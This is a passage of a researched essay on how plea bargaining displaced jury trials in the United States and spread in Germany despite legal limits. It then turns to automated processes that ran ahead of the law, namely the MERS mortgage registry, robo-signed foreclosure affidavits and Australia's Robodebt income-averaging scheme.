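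Prosecutors then turned to a procedure that the new law did not mention. The defendant pleaded guilty, and the prosecutor did not ask the judge to pass sentence. The clerk placed the case "on file", where it stayed as long as the defendant behaved. If the defendant offended again, the prosecutor could revive the case and ask for the sentence. In an early example from Boston in 1830, Jerusha Chase pleaded guilty to stealing from a house and went free after two men guaranteed her good behaviour for $200.

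An outsider would have struggled to notice this. In 1859 the court's public record book listed filed cases only as columns of names, without charges. A citizen would have needed the clerk's abbreviated docket book or the papers of each case to learn that some of these people had pleaded guilty to liquor offences. In 1865 legislators passed an act "To Prevent Evasions", which required a judge's approval before anyone could file a liquor case. They renewed the rule in 1869 and again in 1885, after an interval without it.

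These measures worked for the offences they targeted, but filing continued for other offences and developed into probation, in which an officer supervises a convicted person who stays out of prison. By 1900, pleas followed by filing accounted for 41 percent of all adjudications in the Middlesex court.

Fisher concludes that the outsiders who knowingly took part in the struggle, especially legislators, mostly sided with jury trial. But legislators also helped plea bargaining unintentionally when they wrote the fixed fines and created second-degree murder. In 1866 they gave defendants the right to testify, apparently as a benefit. Jurors came to expect defendants to testify, but those with a criminal record exposed it to the jury if they did, which gave them a new reason to avoid trial. Fisher found no sign that the reform's supporters wanted more guilty pleas.

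### Why judges joined in

Prosecutors could not have extended plea bargaining to the whole docket alone, because judges controlled most sentences and for decades took little part in bargaining. The laws of 1852 and 1865 both relied on a judge's consent as the safeguard, which worked as long as judges had no reason of their own to want more pleas.

That changed in the last quarter of the century, and Fisher traces the cause to the civil courts. The same judges heard civil and criminal cases. Railways and streetcars injured many people, and the resulting lawsuits took far longer than the unpaid debts that had once filled the civil calendar. A judge could not easily force a settlement, since a civil jury usually decided what the loser paid. In a criminal case, the judge could offer a lighter sentence in exchange for a guilty plea. Middlesex judges disposed of 3.3 criminal cases per working day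 in 1859 and 12.4 in 1900, and they spent the time they saved on civil work.

Probation and parole also made the bargain easier to accept. Judges had disliked sentencing people without hearing the evidence, but probation officers could now report on the crime and the defendant's background, and parole boards could adjust a prison term later.

The clerks did not record these bargains the way they had recorded Dana's. In 1900, the records show a reduced or dropped charge for only 6 percent of pleas. Evidence of the other bargains comes from the sentences defendants received, which Fisher compared for several sampled years between 1880 and 1900.

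| Offence and measure | After a guilty plea | After losing at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking and entering: average prison term | 18.7 months | 38.5 months |
| Simple assault: share sent to prison | 21% | 62% |
| Liquor offences: share sent to prison | 15% | 53% |
| Theft: average prison term | 10.7 months | 12.8 months |

The gaps are large except in theft, but they do not prove that anyone made a promise. People accused of worse crimes may have been more likely to insist on a trial, and would have received longer sentences anyway. In the theft cases, defendants who went to trial had stolen goods worth $346 on average, compared with $78 for those who pleaded guilty. The groups are also small, with only 13 assault defendants convicted at trial. Fisher's reading is persuasive because of these gaps together with the plea rate, since it is hard to believe that almost nine in ten defendants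 gave up a trial for nothing.

### Other explanations for the rise

Langbein attributes the shift to guilty pleas mainly to changes in the trial itself. Felony trials in eighteenth-century London were so short that one courtroom could finish a dozen or more in a day. Lawyers seldom appeared, there was almost no law of evidence, and the same jurors heard case after case. Over the next two centuries, lawyers took over the trial, and rules of evidence and procedure multiplied to control them. On this view, Americans made jury trials so elaborate that they could no longer provide one to everyone. In *When Plea Bargaining Became Normal* (2020), the law professor William Ortman grouped Albert Alschuler, another historian of the subject, with Langbein as a supporter of this explanation.

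The Massachusetts records allow a partial test of whether longer trials caused plea bargaining, because trials should then have lengthened before bargaining spread. Murder trials averaged 3.2 days in the 1830s, when no murder case ended in a bargain, and 3.0 days in the 1860s, when almost half did. In the middle-tier courts of Middlesex, judges completed 1.7 trials per working day in 1849 and 1.6 in 1900. Trials there became much slower by 1910, but by then the plea rate had levelled off. Fisher allows that growing complexity may explain why bargaining spread further in the twentieth century, when trials lengthened sharply in places such as Los Angeles. Langbein's account may therefore be better at explaining why trials never came back than why they first declined.

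Evidence has not supported the simple version of the most familiar explanation, that crowded criminal courts led to plea bargaining. Ortman cites work by Milton Heumann and Malcolm Feeley on Connecticut courts, where plea rates were similar whether or not a court was busy. Alschuler thought that caseloads could not account for the rapid growth of bargaining in federal courts in the 1910s, though he believed that the flood of Prohibition cases afterwards made it impossible to retreat from bargaining. Fisher keeps caseload pressure in his explanation but attributes it to civil cases, and adds that officials also needed the power to make an offer worth accepting. Morse, for example, had many burglary cases in 1859 but could not bargain over them.

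Mary Vogel studied Boston's police court, the lowest tier, and argued that its magistrates gave lighter sentences for guilty pleas from the 1830s on as part of a political strategy. Boston's governing class faced riots and a widening electorate, and selective leniency could preserve order while keeping the voters' consent.

Fisher replies that the mercy was too slight for voters to notice. Averaging Vogel's figures for theft and assault, he finds that a guilty plea lowered the chance of prison from 31 to 28 percent and the average fine from $5.38 to $4.81. The police court also had no jury, so a defendant who refused an offer faced the same magistrate at trial. If bargaining had been popular, elected prosecutors would presumably have advertised it, but the official summaries of their work usually combined pleas and verdicts as convictions. The state published separate figures from 1860 to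 1869 and then stopped.

Fisher's rebuttal of Vogel is strong on whether leniency was visible, but weaker on whether politics mattered at all. Court clerks recorded pleas, fines and dates, but not why a judge was lenient, what a lawyer told a client privately, or what a prosecutor hoped to gain at the next election. Fisher calls the records "maddeningly silent" about the motives behind most pleas. Historians can therefore use the archives to rule out some explanations by their timing, and to show that bargaining appeared where officials had the power to bargain. It is much harder to tell how much each cause contributed when several arrived together, as probation, testifying defendants and crowded civil calendars did in Middlesex within a few decades.

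One county's records also cannot establish a national pattern. In Alameda County, California, guilty pleas produced only 40 percent of convictions between 1880 and 1910, according to a study by Lawrence Friedman and Robert Percival that Ortman cites. Friedman and Percival thought that professional police and prosecutors had made trials seem redundant, since these experts had in effect already tried the defendant.

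### How the profession came to accept it

For about half a century, plea bargaining grew in trial courts while the higher-court judges who stated the law disapproved of it. Ortman notes that Alschuler collected many decisions between the Civil War and 1920 in which courts repudiated what lawyers would now call plea bargains.

The wider legal world discovered almost by accident how common guilty pleas had become. In 1920 prosecutors charged the chief judge of Cleveland's municipal court with murder. A jury acquitted him after a trial tainted by perjury, and he later went to prison for perjury. The scandal led a local foundation to commission a survey of the city's criminal courts. The survey, published in 1922, found that 76 percent of people sentenced for felonies in the county's main court in 1919 had pleaded guilty. Surveys elsewhere followed. In 1928 the political scientist Raymond Moley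 published guilty plea rates for more than twenty large cities, and only three were below 60 percent.

The reformers behind these surveys were appalled by what they saw as prosecutors abusing their office and criminals escaping the punishment they deserved. Yet by 1967 a presidential commission on crime was praising plea bargaining for its efficiency and for fitting punishments to individual cases. Ortman attributes the change partly to the Legal Realists, scholars of the 1930s who answered the reformers' objections, and partly to the judges and academics who embraced bargaining in the 1950s and 1960s. A different objection, that bargaining coerces defendants, gained attention only around mid-century, when the courts already depended on pleas.

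Ortman concedes that these arguments may have been rationalisations for a practice that would have survived anyway. That is plausible, because when the profession began its debate, pleas already produced most convictions in most of the cities Moley counted. The profession's approval therefore cannot explain how the practice first spread, though it may help explain why nobody ended it.

The Supreme Court approved guilty pleas made to avoid a heavier penalty in *Brady v. United States* in 1970. Robert Brady had faced a kidnapping charge under a federal law that allowed the death penalty only if a jury recommended it, so a guilty plea removed the risk of execution. He pleaded guilty and later argued that fear of death had forced him to. The justices upheld the plea, reasoning that such a plea can still be voluntary and pointing to advantages for both sides. They also noted that well over three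 quarters of American convictions already rested on guilty pleas.

A year later, in *Santobello v. New York*, Chief Justice Warren Burger gave the practical reason. If every criminal charge went to a full trial, he wrote, governments would need to "multiply by many times" the number of judges and courtrooms. Langbein reads this as an admission that the country cannot afford its Constitution. The argument also shows how delay can help a practice win approval. Governments had spent decades building courts on the assumption that most defendants would plead guilty, and by 1971 the limited size of those courts had become a reason to continue relying on guilty pleas.

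By 2012 the Supreme Court treated plea bargaining as the ordinary process. In *Missouri v. Frye*, it held that a defendant's right to a competent lawyer extends to plea negotiations. Ortman recounts that the opinion quoted two scholars who had written that plea bargaining "is the criminal justice system". The ruling gave defendants a real protection by regulating plea bargaining, which had largely replaced trials.

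### What happened when officials banned it

The Massachusetts laws show that a narrow ban could work. The share of liquor cases that went to trial rose from 23 percent in 1849 to 40 percent in 1859, although some of that increase came from an 1855 law that made imprisonment mandatory, which gave defendants less to gain by pleading guilty.

Alaska tried something much broader in 1975, when its attorney general, Avrum Gross, ordered the state's prosecutors to stop bargaining over charges and sentences. He didn't need new legislation because Alaska's local prosecutors worked for him. Many lawyers expected the courts to stop functioning.

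The Alaska Judicial Council, a state body that studies the courts, compared cases from before and after the order banning plea bargaining and found that they moved faster after it. Trials increased substantially but remained few, and defendants kept pleading guilty at about the same rate. Sentences grew harsher mainly for people with less serious offences and clean records. By the mid-1980s prosecutors had widely resumed bargaining over charges, and the state abandoned the policy in the early 1990s.

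Burger's claim that courts would need many times more judges assumed that defendants would demand trials if nobody offered them a deal, but most defendants did not do so under Alaska's ban on plea bargaining. The ban also disappointed critics who had hoped it would bring back the jury. Perhaps defendants still expected judges to be more lenient with people who admitted guilt, or perhaps many had no defence, like the defendants without lawyers in 1790. The plea rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Alaska is also a small state with unusually centralised prosecution, so its results are a poor guide to how a ban would have worked in Chicago or Los Angeles.

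The shift to guilty pleas is hard to reverse partly because the rest of the system adapts to it. Early supporters of public defenders, the salaried lawyers who represent the poor, promoted them partly as a way to get more guilty pleas from guilty clients. In Los Angeles in 1913–14, the new public defender resolved 70 percent of cases by plea, compared with 49 percent for lawyers paid by defendants, according to figures Fisher cites. Trial skills also decline. The National Center for State Courts' *Preserving the Future of Juries and Jury Trials* describes a loop in which fewer trials leave lawyers and judges less prepared for them, which further reduces trials and increases the pressure to bargain.

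### Who lost control

Jurors clearly lost power when guilty pleas replaced trials. In a trial, ordinary citizens could acquit a defendant and stop the state from punishing him, whatever officials thought. They have no part in a case that ends in a plea. Much of their power passed to prosecutors. A plea still needs a judge's approval, and judges still pass sentence, but Langbein argues that in practice the prosecutor now decides both guilt and sentence, largely out of public view. Fisher adds that modern sentencing guidelines, which narrow a judge's choices, have given much of the criminal code the structure of the old liquor laws.

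Jurors were badly placed to resist because they served only briefly and no organisation represented them. Judges and lawyers might have been expected to defend the constitutional rule, but their work became lighter as juries disappeared. This may be why the rule did not hold despite its deep roots in American law. Prosecutors achieved much of the change through what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, using the existing power to drop a charge and the existing habit of filing a case to bargain for guilty pleas.

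Guilty pleas moved judgment from jurors to prosecutors, who are also people and whom Massachusetts voters elected from 1856. The case is therefore good evidence that a guarantee can remain in force while the decision it protects passes to someone else, but it offers no example of a decision passing to a machine.

Not everyone regards the transfer as a loss. Frank Easterbrook, the best-known academic defender of plea bargaining, compares it to a market in which the defendant owns a right to trial and may exchange it for something he values more, such as a shorter sentence. Banning the exchange would leave him with fewer choices. The 1967 commission thought that bargains brought some certainty and flexibility to a rigid and erratic system. The trials that bargaining displaced also had flaws. A defendant in eighteenth-century London usually had no lawyer, could not testify under oath, and might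 be hanged within days if condemned to death.

Langbein agrees that nobody should want those trials back. He objects that the framers had public purposes in mind for the jury, so the right was not only the defendant's to waive, and that a waiver is hardly voluntary when the authorities set the penalty for refusing. He doubts that many innocent people plead guilty to crimes committed by strangers, but thinks that some do. Plea bargains also falsify the record, since a person who committed murder can appear in the statistics as guilty of manslaughter.

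Easterbrook's argument is strongest when the evidence is clear and the discount for pleading guilty is small. As the gap between the offer and the threatened sentence widens, an innocent defendant has more reason to accept, and the plea becomes weaker evidence of guilt. Whether or not plea bargaining is better than trial, Americans never faced a single decision about replacing jury trials with guilty pleas. Legislators considered liquor fines, degrees of murder and the rights of witnesses separately, and the Supreme Court ruled on bargaining only after jury trials had largely disappeared.

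Langbein recommends that Americans look to continental Europe, where laypeople sit beside professional judges in trials simple enough for courts to hold in every serious case. German judges were already making bargains of their own when he published this advice in 1992.

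## Surveys of German judges: what happened when a law arrived after the practice

In 1979 Langbein called Germany a "land without plea bargaining". The label was plausible because German law gives courts much less room to accept a deal than American law does. In *The Constitutionality of Negotiated Criminal Judgments in Germany*, Weigend and Turner identify two principles that hindered such deals.

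One principle is the court's duty to find out the truth itself. Judges receive the investigation file before the trial, and the presiding judge calls and questions the witnesses. A defendant cannot end the case by pleading guilty, and even a full confession in open court does not necessarily end the duty to investigate. The other principle, which has constitutional status, is that a punishment must match the offender's guilt. A court violates it by cutting a sentence merely to save time, or by raising the sentence of someone who refused a deal.

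Germany is therefore a harder test than the United States. An American defendant can give up his own right by pleading guilty, but a German defendant cannot release the court from its duty.

German courts also had less need to bargain. They have no juries, and the legislature had created shortcuts for minor offences. Prosecutors may drop a case if the suspect pays money to the state or a charity. A judge may also impose a fine or a short suspended sentence in writing, with a trial only if the defendant objects. Unlike bargaining, these procedures had parliament's approval.

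### Three decades without a statute

Judges bargained anyway. The Federal Constitutional Court (2013) said the practice had been obvious since at least the 1970s. Weigend and Turner describe how it usually worked. A defence lawyer or a judge suggested a private talk, and the presiding judge offered a fairly lenient sentence if the defendant confessed or the defence stopped asking for more evidence. The prosecutor seldom negotiated but could threaten to appeal. Normally everyone agreed not to appeal, so higher courts saw only the deals that went wrong.

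Weigend and Turner think several causes combined. White-collar cases multiplied, and German procedure was poorly suited to them because it required documents to be read aloud in court. A new generation of well-paid defence lawyers learnt to prolong trials with repeated motions. The German states hired too few staff to keep up and measured judges and prosecutors by the number of cases they finished.

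Bernd Schünemann, a Munich law professor, surveyed judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers in 1986–87 and received 1,195 completed questionnaires. Respondents put the share of cases that ended in a bargain at almost 16 percent, and at almost 27 percent for economic crime. Schünemann (2023) recalls, in a review of later research, that many respondents seemed relieved to talk about something everyone had kept quiet.

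In 1997 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal appeal court, issued rules for bargains instead of prohibiting them. Some years later it asked the legislature to act, a request that *The German “Verständigung” and Consensual Elements in German Criminal Trials* (2020) calls a "cry for help". Parliament ratified the practice with a statute in July 2009. The article describes this as legitimation after the fact and as an example of the "normative force of the factual", the jurist Georg Jellinek's phrase for how an existing state of affairs can come to count as a rule.

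The main provision is section 257c of the Code of Criminal Procedure. Together with related sections, it permits bargains on these conditions:

- The court must still investigate the facts, and a bargain can never be the sole basis of a judgment.
- The bargain may cover the sentence but not the verdict. The court may promise a range, but not an exact sentence.
- The prosecutor must consent.
- The court and the parties must conclude the bargain at the trial hearing. The judge has to report any earlier talks there, enter the bargain in the record and mention it in the written judgment.
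- Before the defendant agrees, the court must explain when its promise would cease to bind it.
- Nobody may waive the right to appeal.

Most of these conditions are meant to make each bargain visible enough for the public, the prosecution and the appeal courts to check it, and do not limit how often courts may bargain.

### What judges admitted in 2012

Several convicted defendants took their cases to the Constitutional Court, and some challenged section 257c itself. The Court appointed Karsten Altenhain, a law professor in Düsseldorf, to find out what judges were doing. Between April and August 2012 he interviewed 190 criminal judges in North Rhine-Westphalia, along with control groups of 68 prosecutors and 76 defence lawyers.

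The judges estimated that bargains had ended 17.9 percent of criminal proceedings in local courts in 2011, and 23 percent in regional courts, which try the more serious cases. Slightly more than half thought courts could well be breaking the rules in over half of bargained cases. Asked about their own work, 46.7 percent said they did not mention the bargain in the written reasons, 54.4 percent saw no need to record talks that had failed, and 38.3 percent admitted they did not always check whether a confession was credible. According to 27.4 percent, defendants still waived their right to appeal, although the statute had forbidden such waivers.

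The judges admitted this to an expert working for the Constitutional Court, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated. But they all came from a single state and had worked under the new law for less than three years.

### The ruling of March 2013

One case before the Court shows how little investigation a bargain could involve. Two men were on trial in Berlin for two aggravated robberies. The presiding judge told them that a contested trial could end in an acquittal or in at least three years' imprisonment for each robbery, but that if they confessed, the court might treat the robberies as minor cases and suspend the sentences. They had 85 minutes to decide. They confessed by simply confirming the indictment, and the court based its findings entirely on their statements.

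The Federal Constitutional Court overturned the conviction of the man who had complained, because a confession that merely refers to the indictment gives a judge nothing to check. The trial court had not told the complainants in the other cases that its promise might lapse, and the Constitutional Court ruled for them too.

But the Court upheld the statute. It reasoned that widespread violations make a law unconstitutional only if a defect in the law itself causes them, and it found no such defect "at present". Judges had been bargaining for three decades, and the safeguards had been in force for only a short time.

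The justices also read the conditions strictly. They declared every informal deal, meaning one made outside the statutory rules, illegal. Judges had to test a confession at the hearing, not just compare it with the investigation file. Prosecutors had to refuse illegal deals and appeal against judgments based on them. The legislature had to keep reviewing whether the safeguards worked. If the safeguards could not stop courts from continuing to ignore the rules to a significant extent, the legislature would have to step in, or the situation would become unconstitutional.

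The justices wrote that under the German constitution "practice follows the law and the law does not follow practice". This was a clear instruction to judges, but it was wrong about the previous thirty years, since Parliament had legislated for something judges were already doing.

Weigend and Turner write that the Constitutional Court had placed bargaining "on probation". In their view, the courts had become so dependent on bargaining that striking down the statute might have led lower-court judges to rebel openly, which would have called the Constitutional Court's authority into question. If they are right, the Court still had the legal power to refuse in 2013 but could hardly have used it.

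### The evaluation of 2020

The Justice Ministry later commissioned the review that the Court had demanded, and three universities carried it out between 2018 and 2020. Altenhain, Jahn and Kinzig (2020), in *Die Praxis der Verständigung im Strafprozess*, combined six methods because they expected each one to miss something. They analysed 188 appeal decisions and 82 case files, and asked judges at selected courts to fill in a questionnaire for each case. They also surveyed 1,567 judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers online, held 609 telephone interviews, and questioned the heads of prosecution offices.

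They concluded that informal deals remained part of German criminal practice and found violations of every rule on bargaining. The most useful figures come from their telephone interviews with a random nationwide sample. They calculated the rates in the first four rows below from what respondents said about their own cases.

| Telephone interviews | Judges | Specialist defence lawyers |
|---|---|---|
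| Local courts: trials in 2018 that ended in a bargain | 12.2% | 33.4% |
| Regional courts: trials in 2018 that ended in a bargain | 13.2% | 26.7% |
| Local courts: bargains that were informal | 31.7% | 45.4% |
| Regional courts: bargains that were informal | 7.0% | 20.2% |
| Respondents who had ever made an informal deal in a local court | 55.0% | 79.0% |
| Respondents who had ever made an informal deal in a regional court | 22.0% | 70.1% |

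Official statistics implied that bargains ended only 1.5 percent of cases in local courts. Even the judges' estimate was about eight times as high, so the statistics seem to omit most of the bargains made there.

Local judges average 228 trials a year, compared with 46 for regional judges. Altenhain and colleagues suspect that this heavier caseload makes local judges readier to skip rules they find slow and complicated. Only 65.6 percent of local judges said they always checked a bargained confession, compared with 91.5 percent of regional judges. The most common check was comparing the confession with the file, a check the Constitutional Court had expressly called inadequate.

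When a judge accepts a brief confession after consulting only the file, the police and prosecutors who compiled that file have in effect established the facts. The judge still signs the judgment and chooses the sentence, but the decision on guilt has become largely nominal, even though the system obliges the judge to find the truth. Courts can convict innocent people this way. Of the defence lawyers surveyed, 81.8 percent reported confessions that they believed were false in cases where a judge had named both the sentence for a confession and the higher one after a full trial.

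Prosecutors did little to prevent informal deals. They brought ten of the 199 appeals in the decisions that Altenhain and colleagues studied. This is weak evidence on its own, because German prosecutors rarely appeal in other cases either. But 82.5 percent of prosecution offices had no general guidance on when to refuse a bargain, and about two thirds of their heads thought their own measures did not help to uncover violations.

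Lay judges, who sit beside the professionals in some courts, might answer less defensively. Iberl and Kinzig (2023), in *Die Rolle der Schöffen bei Absprachen im Strafprozess*, surveyed almost 9,000 of them online with the support of all 16 state justice administrations. They asked each lay judge to estimate how many bargains had occurred in their trials since 2014, how many they had helped to decide, how many had gone ahead without them although they were at the court, and how many they had thought unlawful. Iberl and Kinzig conclude by writing of the "(lacking) participation" of lay judges in bargains. When the professionals settle a deal among themselves, lay judges lose influence, much as American jurors did through plea bargaining. The survey probably misses the most secretive deals, because lay judges cannot count deals they never heard about.

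### Containment or legitimation

Judges reported that bargaining declined after 2013. Estimates for 2018 were lower than those for 2011, although the earlier survey covered only one state. A third of the judges who bargained told Altenhain and colleagues that the ruling had affected how often they did so, and nine in ten of these said they now bargained less. Their most common explanation was that bargains had become easier to overturn on appeal.

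Schünemann believes the decline is an artefact of the surveys. Of the 67 courts the researchers selected for the case questionnaires, only 41 took part, and one entire state declined. He asks what those who refused had to hide, and suspects that the strict ruling made those who did answer more guarded. He thinks bargaining now has much more influence than in the 1980s, because the law has made it respectable. Schünemann represented one of the complainants in 2013, so he is not neutral, and he bases his view of the trend partly on his own experience and conversations with defence lawyers.

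His suspicion about the answers is nevertheless reasonable, and Altenhain and colleagues share some of it. They think judges in particular gave socially acceptable replies, because judges are responsible for following the rules. Defence lawyers can speak more freely but may exaggerate, and they appear before many courts. The true rates could lie between the two columns of the table or outside them. The judges' figures for informal deals are probably closer to a minimum, since few judges would falsely admit to breaking the rules. Some judges who denied making informal deals also described conduct that broke the rules, apparently without realising it.

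The best evidence that bargaining was contained comes from record-keeping and appeals. In 2012 almost half of the judges left the bargain out of their written reasons, while in the later interviews only 11.7 percent of local judges said such omissions occurred. In the decisions that Altenhain and colleagues analysed, appeal courts upheld 39 percent of the complaints about bargaining rules between March 2013 and the end of 2018. Other studies of criminal appeals had found success rates of at most 15 percent.

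Very few parties to a bargain complained. In 2018 the appeal courts gave reasoned decisions in 20 cases involving bargains, while local and regional courts disposed of about 519,000 criminal cases. Even at the low official rates, thousands of those cases must have ended in a bargain. An appeal requires someone who wants to undo the result, and a bargain normally gives everyone something they wanted. Weigend and Turner had foreseen this difficulty with the 2013 ruling, calling the Court too optimistic about imposing technical rules on a practice built on consent.

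The usual sentence reduction for a bargained confession also changed little. Judges in 2012 put it at between a quarter and a third, and in the later interviews it was typically about a quarter. The statute seems to have improved the paperwork, especially in regional courts, much more than it restored the search for truth. Schünemann thinks the judges who ignore the statute regard its formalities as worthless and believe an informal deal can be fairer, because the statute makes a defendant confess first and then rely on a promise that the court may withdraw.

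But German courts bargained less than American ones. Even by the defence lawyers' estimates, about two thirds of trials ended without a bargain, whereas guilty pleas account for nearly all federal convictions in the United States. The duty to investigate may have slowed the spread of bargaining. Another likely reason for the difference is that Germany resolves many simple cases before trial, through written procedures and conditional dismissals, and in America those are the cases that most often end in a plea.

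The legislature's duty to intervene has so far proved weak. In April 2021 a three-judge chamber of the Constitutional Court said that the evaluation had found no structural defect in the statute, and that regional courts mostly complied with the transparency rules. Schünemann objects that the 2013 ruling required action if courts ignored the law "to a significant extent", a much stricter standard than majority compliance in the courts that comply more. In 2023 he quoted an observation in a commentary on the code that nobody had drawn any constitutional consequences from the findings.

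Altenhain and colleagues also questioned 38 judges, prosecutors and research staff at the Federal Court of Justice and the federal prosecutor's office, and only one wanted to ban bargaining. The group favoured hiring many more judicial staff as the most effective way to reduce informal deals.

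## Lawsuits and official inquiries: automation that ran ahead of the law

Lawyers and judges replaced trials with plea bargains without using software, and historians have had to infer many of their motives from criminal sentences and dates. Some later changes involved software and led to lawsuits or public inquiries, where investigators could demand emails, legal advice and case data. Three are especially well documented: a private database that replaced part of the American land records, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically, and a program that advised US immigration officers on whom to detain.

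### The mortgage industry's private register

In the United States, county offices keep public records of who owns each piece of land and who has a claim on it, such as a mortgage. When one bank sells a home loan to another, it typically prepares an assignment, a document that transfers the mortgage, and records it with the county, according to Nolo's *What Is MERS*.

This became a burden in the 1990s, when lenders were packaging more loans into securities and a loan could change hands several times in a few months. Mondaq's *The Myths And Merits Of MERS*, which defends the industry's solution, describes county offices struggling with the volume. Updating the records for a modest portfolio could take up to six months. Error rates as high as 33 percent were common, with assignments missing or in the wrong order.

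Mortgage companies, together with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed firms that buy home loans, therefore set up the Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS) in the mid-1990s. Its chief executive, Arnold (2010), told the Senate in *Testimony of Mr. R.K. Arnold* that MERS kept a database of changes in who owned each loan and who collected the payments. It also appeared in the county records as the "common agent" of its members. Members paid between $264 and $7,500 a year, plus $6.95 for each loan they registered this way.

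A hypothetical loan shows the difference. Bank A lends money to a home buyer and sells the loan to Bank B, which sells it to C, a trust that issues securities. The buyer then stops paying.

| Event | County recording | MERS |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the loan | A records the mortgage in its own name | A records the mortgage in the name of MERS, as its agent, and registers the loan in the database |
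| A sells to B | A signs an assignment, and B pays the county to record it | The members update the database, and the county record stays the same |
| B sells to C | B signs a second assignment, and C records it | The members update the database again |
| The buyer defaults | C points to the recorded assignments and forecloses | MERS forecloses in its own name (until 2011), or someone signs an assignment from MERS to C, and C forecloses |

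MERS had only about fifty employees, so it let its members' staff sign documents on its behalf. By 2010 about 20,000 people who worked for banks, servicers and law firms were also officers of MERS. The person who signed an assignment for MERS often worked for the company that benefited.

By then members had registered more than 60 million loans, and by common estimates MERS appeared in the public record for over half of new American mortgages. Homeowners who searched county records often could not find out who owned their debt. According to the ABA Journal's *Was Mortgage Registration System Built on ‘Foundation of Sand’?*, Christopher Peterson, a law professor at the University of Utah, did not consider the MERS database authoritative either. He compared MERS to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because it claimed to own mortgages while acting as an agent for others who also claimed to own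 them. *Two Faces* (Peterson, 2011) discusses the legal theory behind this arrangement.

One official, the clerk of Suffolk County, New York, tried to stop MERS in 2001 by refusing to record mortgages in its name. MERS sued, and in 2006 the state's highest court ordered the clerk to accept them. The recording law gave a clerk no power to reject a document that met its formal requirements, even if the clerk objected to how lenders were using the public record.

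It was also unclear whether lenders had broken any rule by leaving assignments unrecorded. In most states, recording protects a buyer against rival claims but is optional. Pennsylvania counties sued MERS for the fees they had lost, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that state law imposed no general duty to record every transfer.

Foreclosure was more difficult for the industry, because a lender must show that it has the right to take someone's home. State courts disagreed about whether MERS could provide that right. In 2009 the Kansas Supreme Court compared MERS to a straw man and refused to reopen a foreclosure that had wiped out a mortgage in its name. That same month, Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled that a lender could foreclose without recording the sales of the underlying debt. Minnesota's legislature had ratified the practice in 2004, before the foreclosure crisis, by passing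 a law that allowed an agent to hold the recorded mortgage.

In 2012 Washington's Supreme Court held that MERS was not a lawful beneficiary (the party whose loan the property secures) if it had never held the borrower's promissory note. Oregon's Supreme Court agreed on that point in 2013 but did not require lenders to record every transfer that happened automatically when the note was sold. Neither court ordered the industry to return to county recording.

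### Affidavits that nobody read

About half the states require a lender to go to court before foreclosing. The lender usually files an affidavit, in which someone with personal knowledge of the loan records swears to what the borrower owes and who is entitled to collect it. If the borrower does not respond, a judge may have little other evidence.

After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, servicers needed far more of these statements than their staff could check. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified in 2009 that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute if he did nothing else for eight hours every working day. The law required the signer to know the facts, but he had not verified the information he was swearing to. Other large servicers worked in much the same way. The press called the practice "robo-signing", although people signed the documents.

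Robo-signing went beyond MERS, since servicers also signed unread affidavits for loans outside the database, but the two problems made each other worse. Without a public chain of assignments, courts relied more on the lender's word about who owned the loan, and in a number of reported cases lenders had trouble proving ownership. Defenders of the banks replied that most of these borrowers had stopped paying. That is a fair point about how many people wrongly lost their homes, but it does not answer the complaint that nobody had checked the affidavits.

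In February 2012 the five largest servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money was reduced debts and cheaper refinancing for borrowers. About $1.5 billion went in cash to people who had lost their homes, roughly $1,500 each. The servicers promised that anyone signing an affidavit in future would have personal knowledge based on a review of the records. The state attorneys general kept their claims against MERS out of the deal.

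MERS survived, and lenders still register new mortgages with it. In 2011, after federal regulators intervened, it barred members from foreclosing in its name and required them to record an assignment before foreclosing. Since 2018 it has belonged to the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange. Regulators and courts therefore corrected foreclosure, the last step of the process, but left the private register of loan sales in place.

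### Averaged income and false debts in Australia

Australia's Social Security Act bases income support on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, raised debts by taking the income employers had reported to the tax office, often as a yearly total, and spreading it evenly across fortnights. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview.

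A hypothetical example with simplified rates shows how averaging creates a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Mia has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $500 in each. She then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13 and correctly receives nothing.

1. Her employer reports an annual income of $26,000.
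2. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that Mia earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.
3. At $1,000, her benefit should have fallen by half of $900, from $500 to $50.
4. She received $500, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850.
5. A 10 percent penalty brings the debt to $6,435.

Mia reported everything correctly and owes nothing. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, the average would have matched her real income. Averaging therefore works for people with steady pay but fails for those who move in and out of work, who are among the most likely to need income support. The calculation would also have been right if the employer had given the exact dates of Mia's job, but employers could report the whole financial year instead.

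The department had matched tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked about 20,000 files to investigate, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay information.

Under Robodebt, the discrepancy became enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department planned to apply this to 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years up to mid-2013, and it later added more years. Recipients had to explain their old earnings online, though the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to keep people from calling.

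The online system opened fully in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. Officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. Pilots had already shown that about 60 percent of people would not respond. Some had moved, and others did not understand what the department was asking for. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

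### What the officials had been told

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security law, advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. That year Human Services also compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences were presumably small, so the figure does not mean that 95 percent of the debts were baseless, but it gave Human Services good reason to doubt the method.

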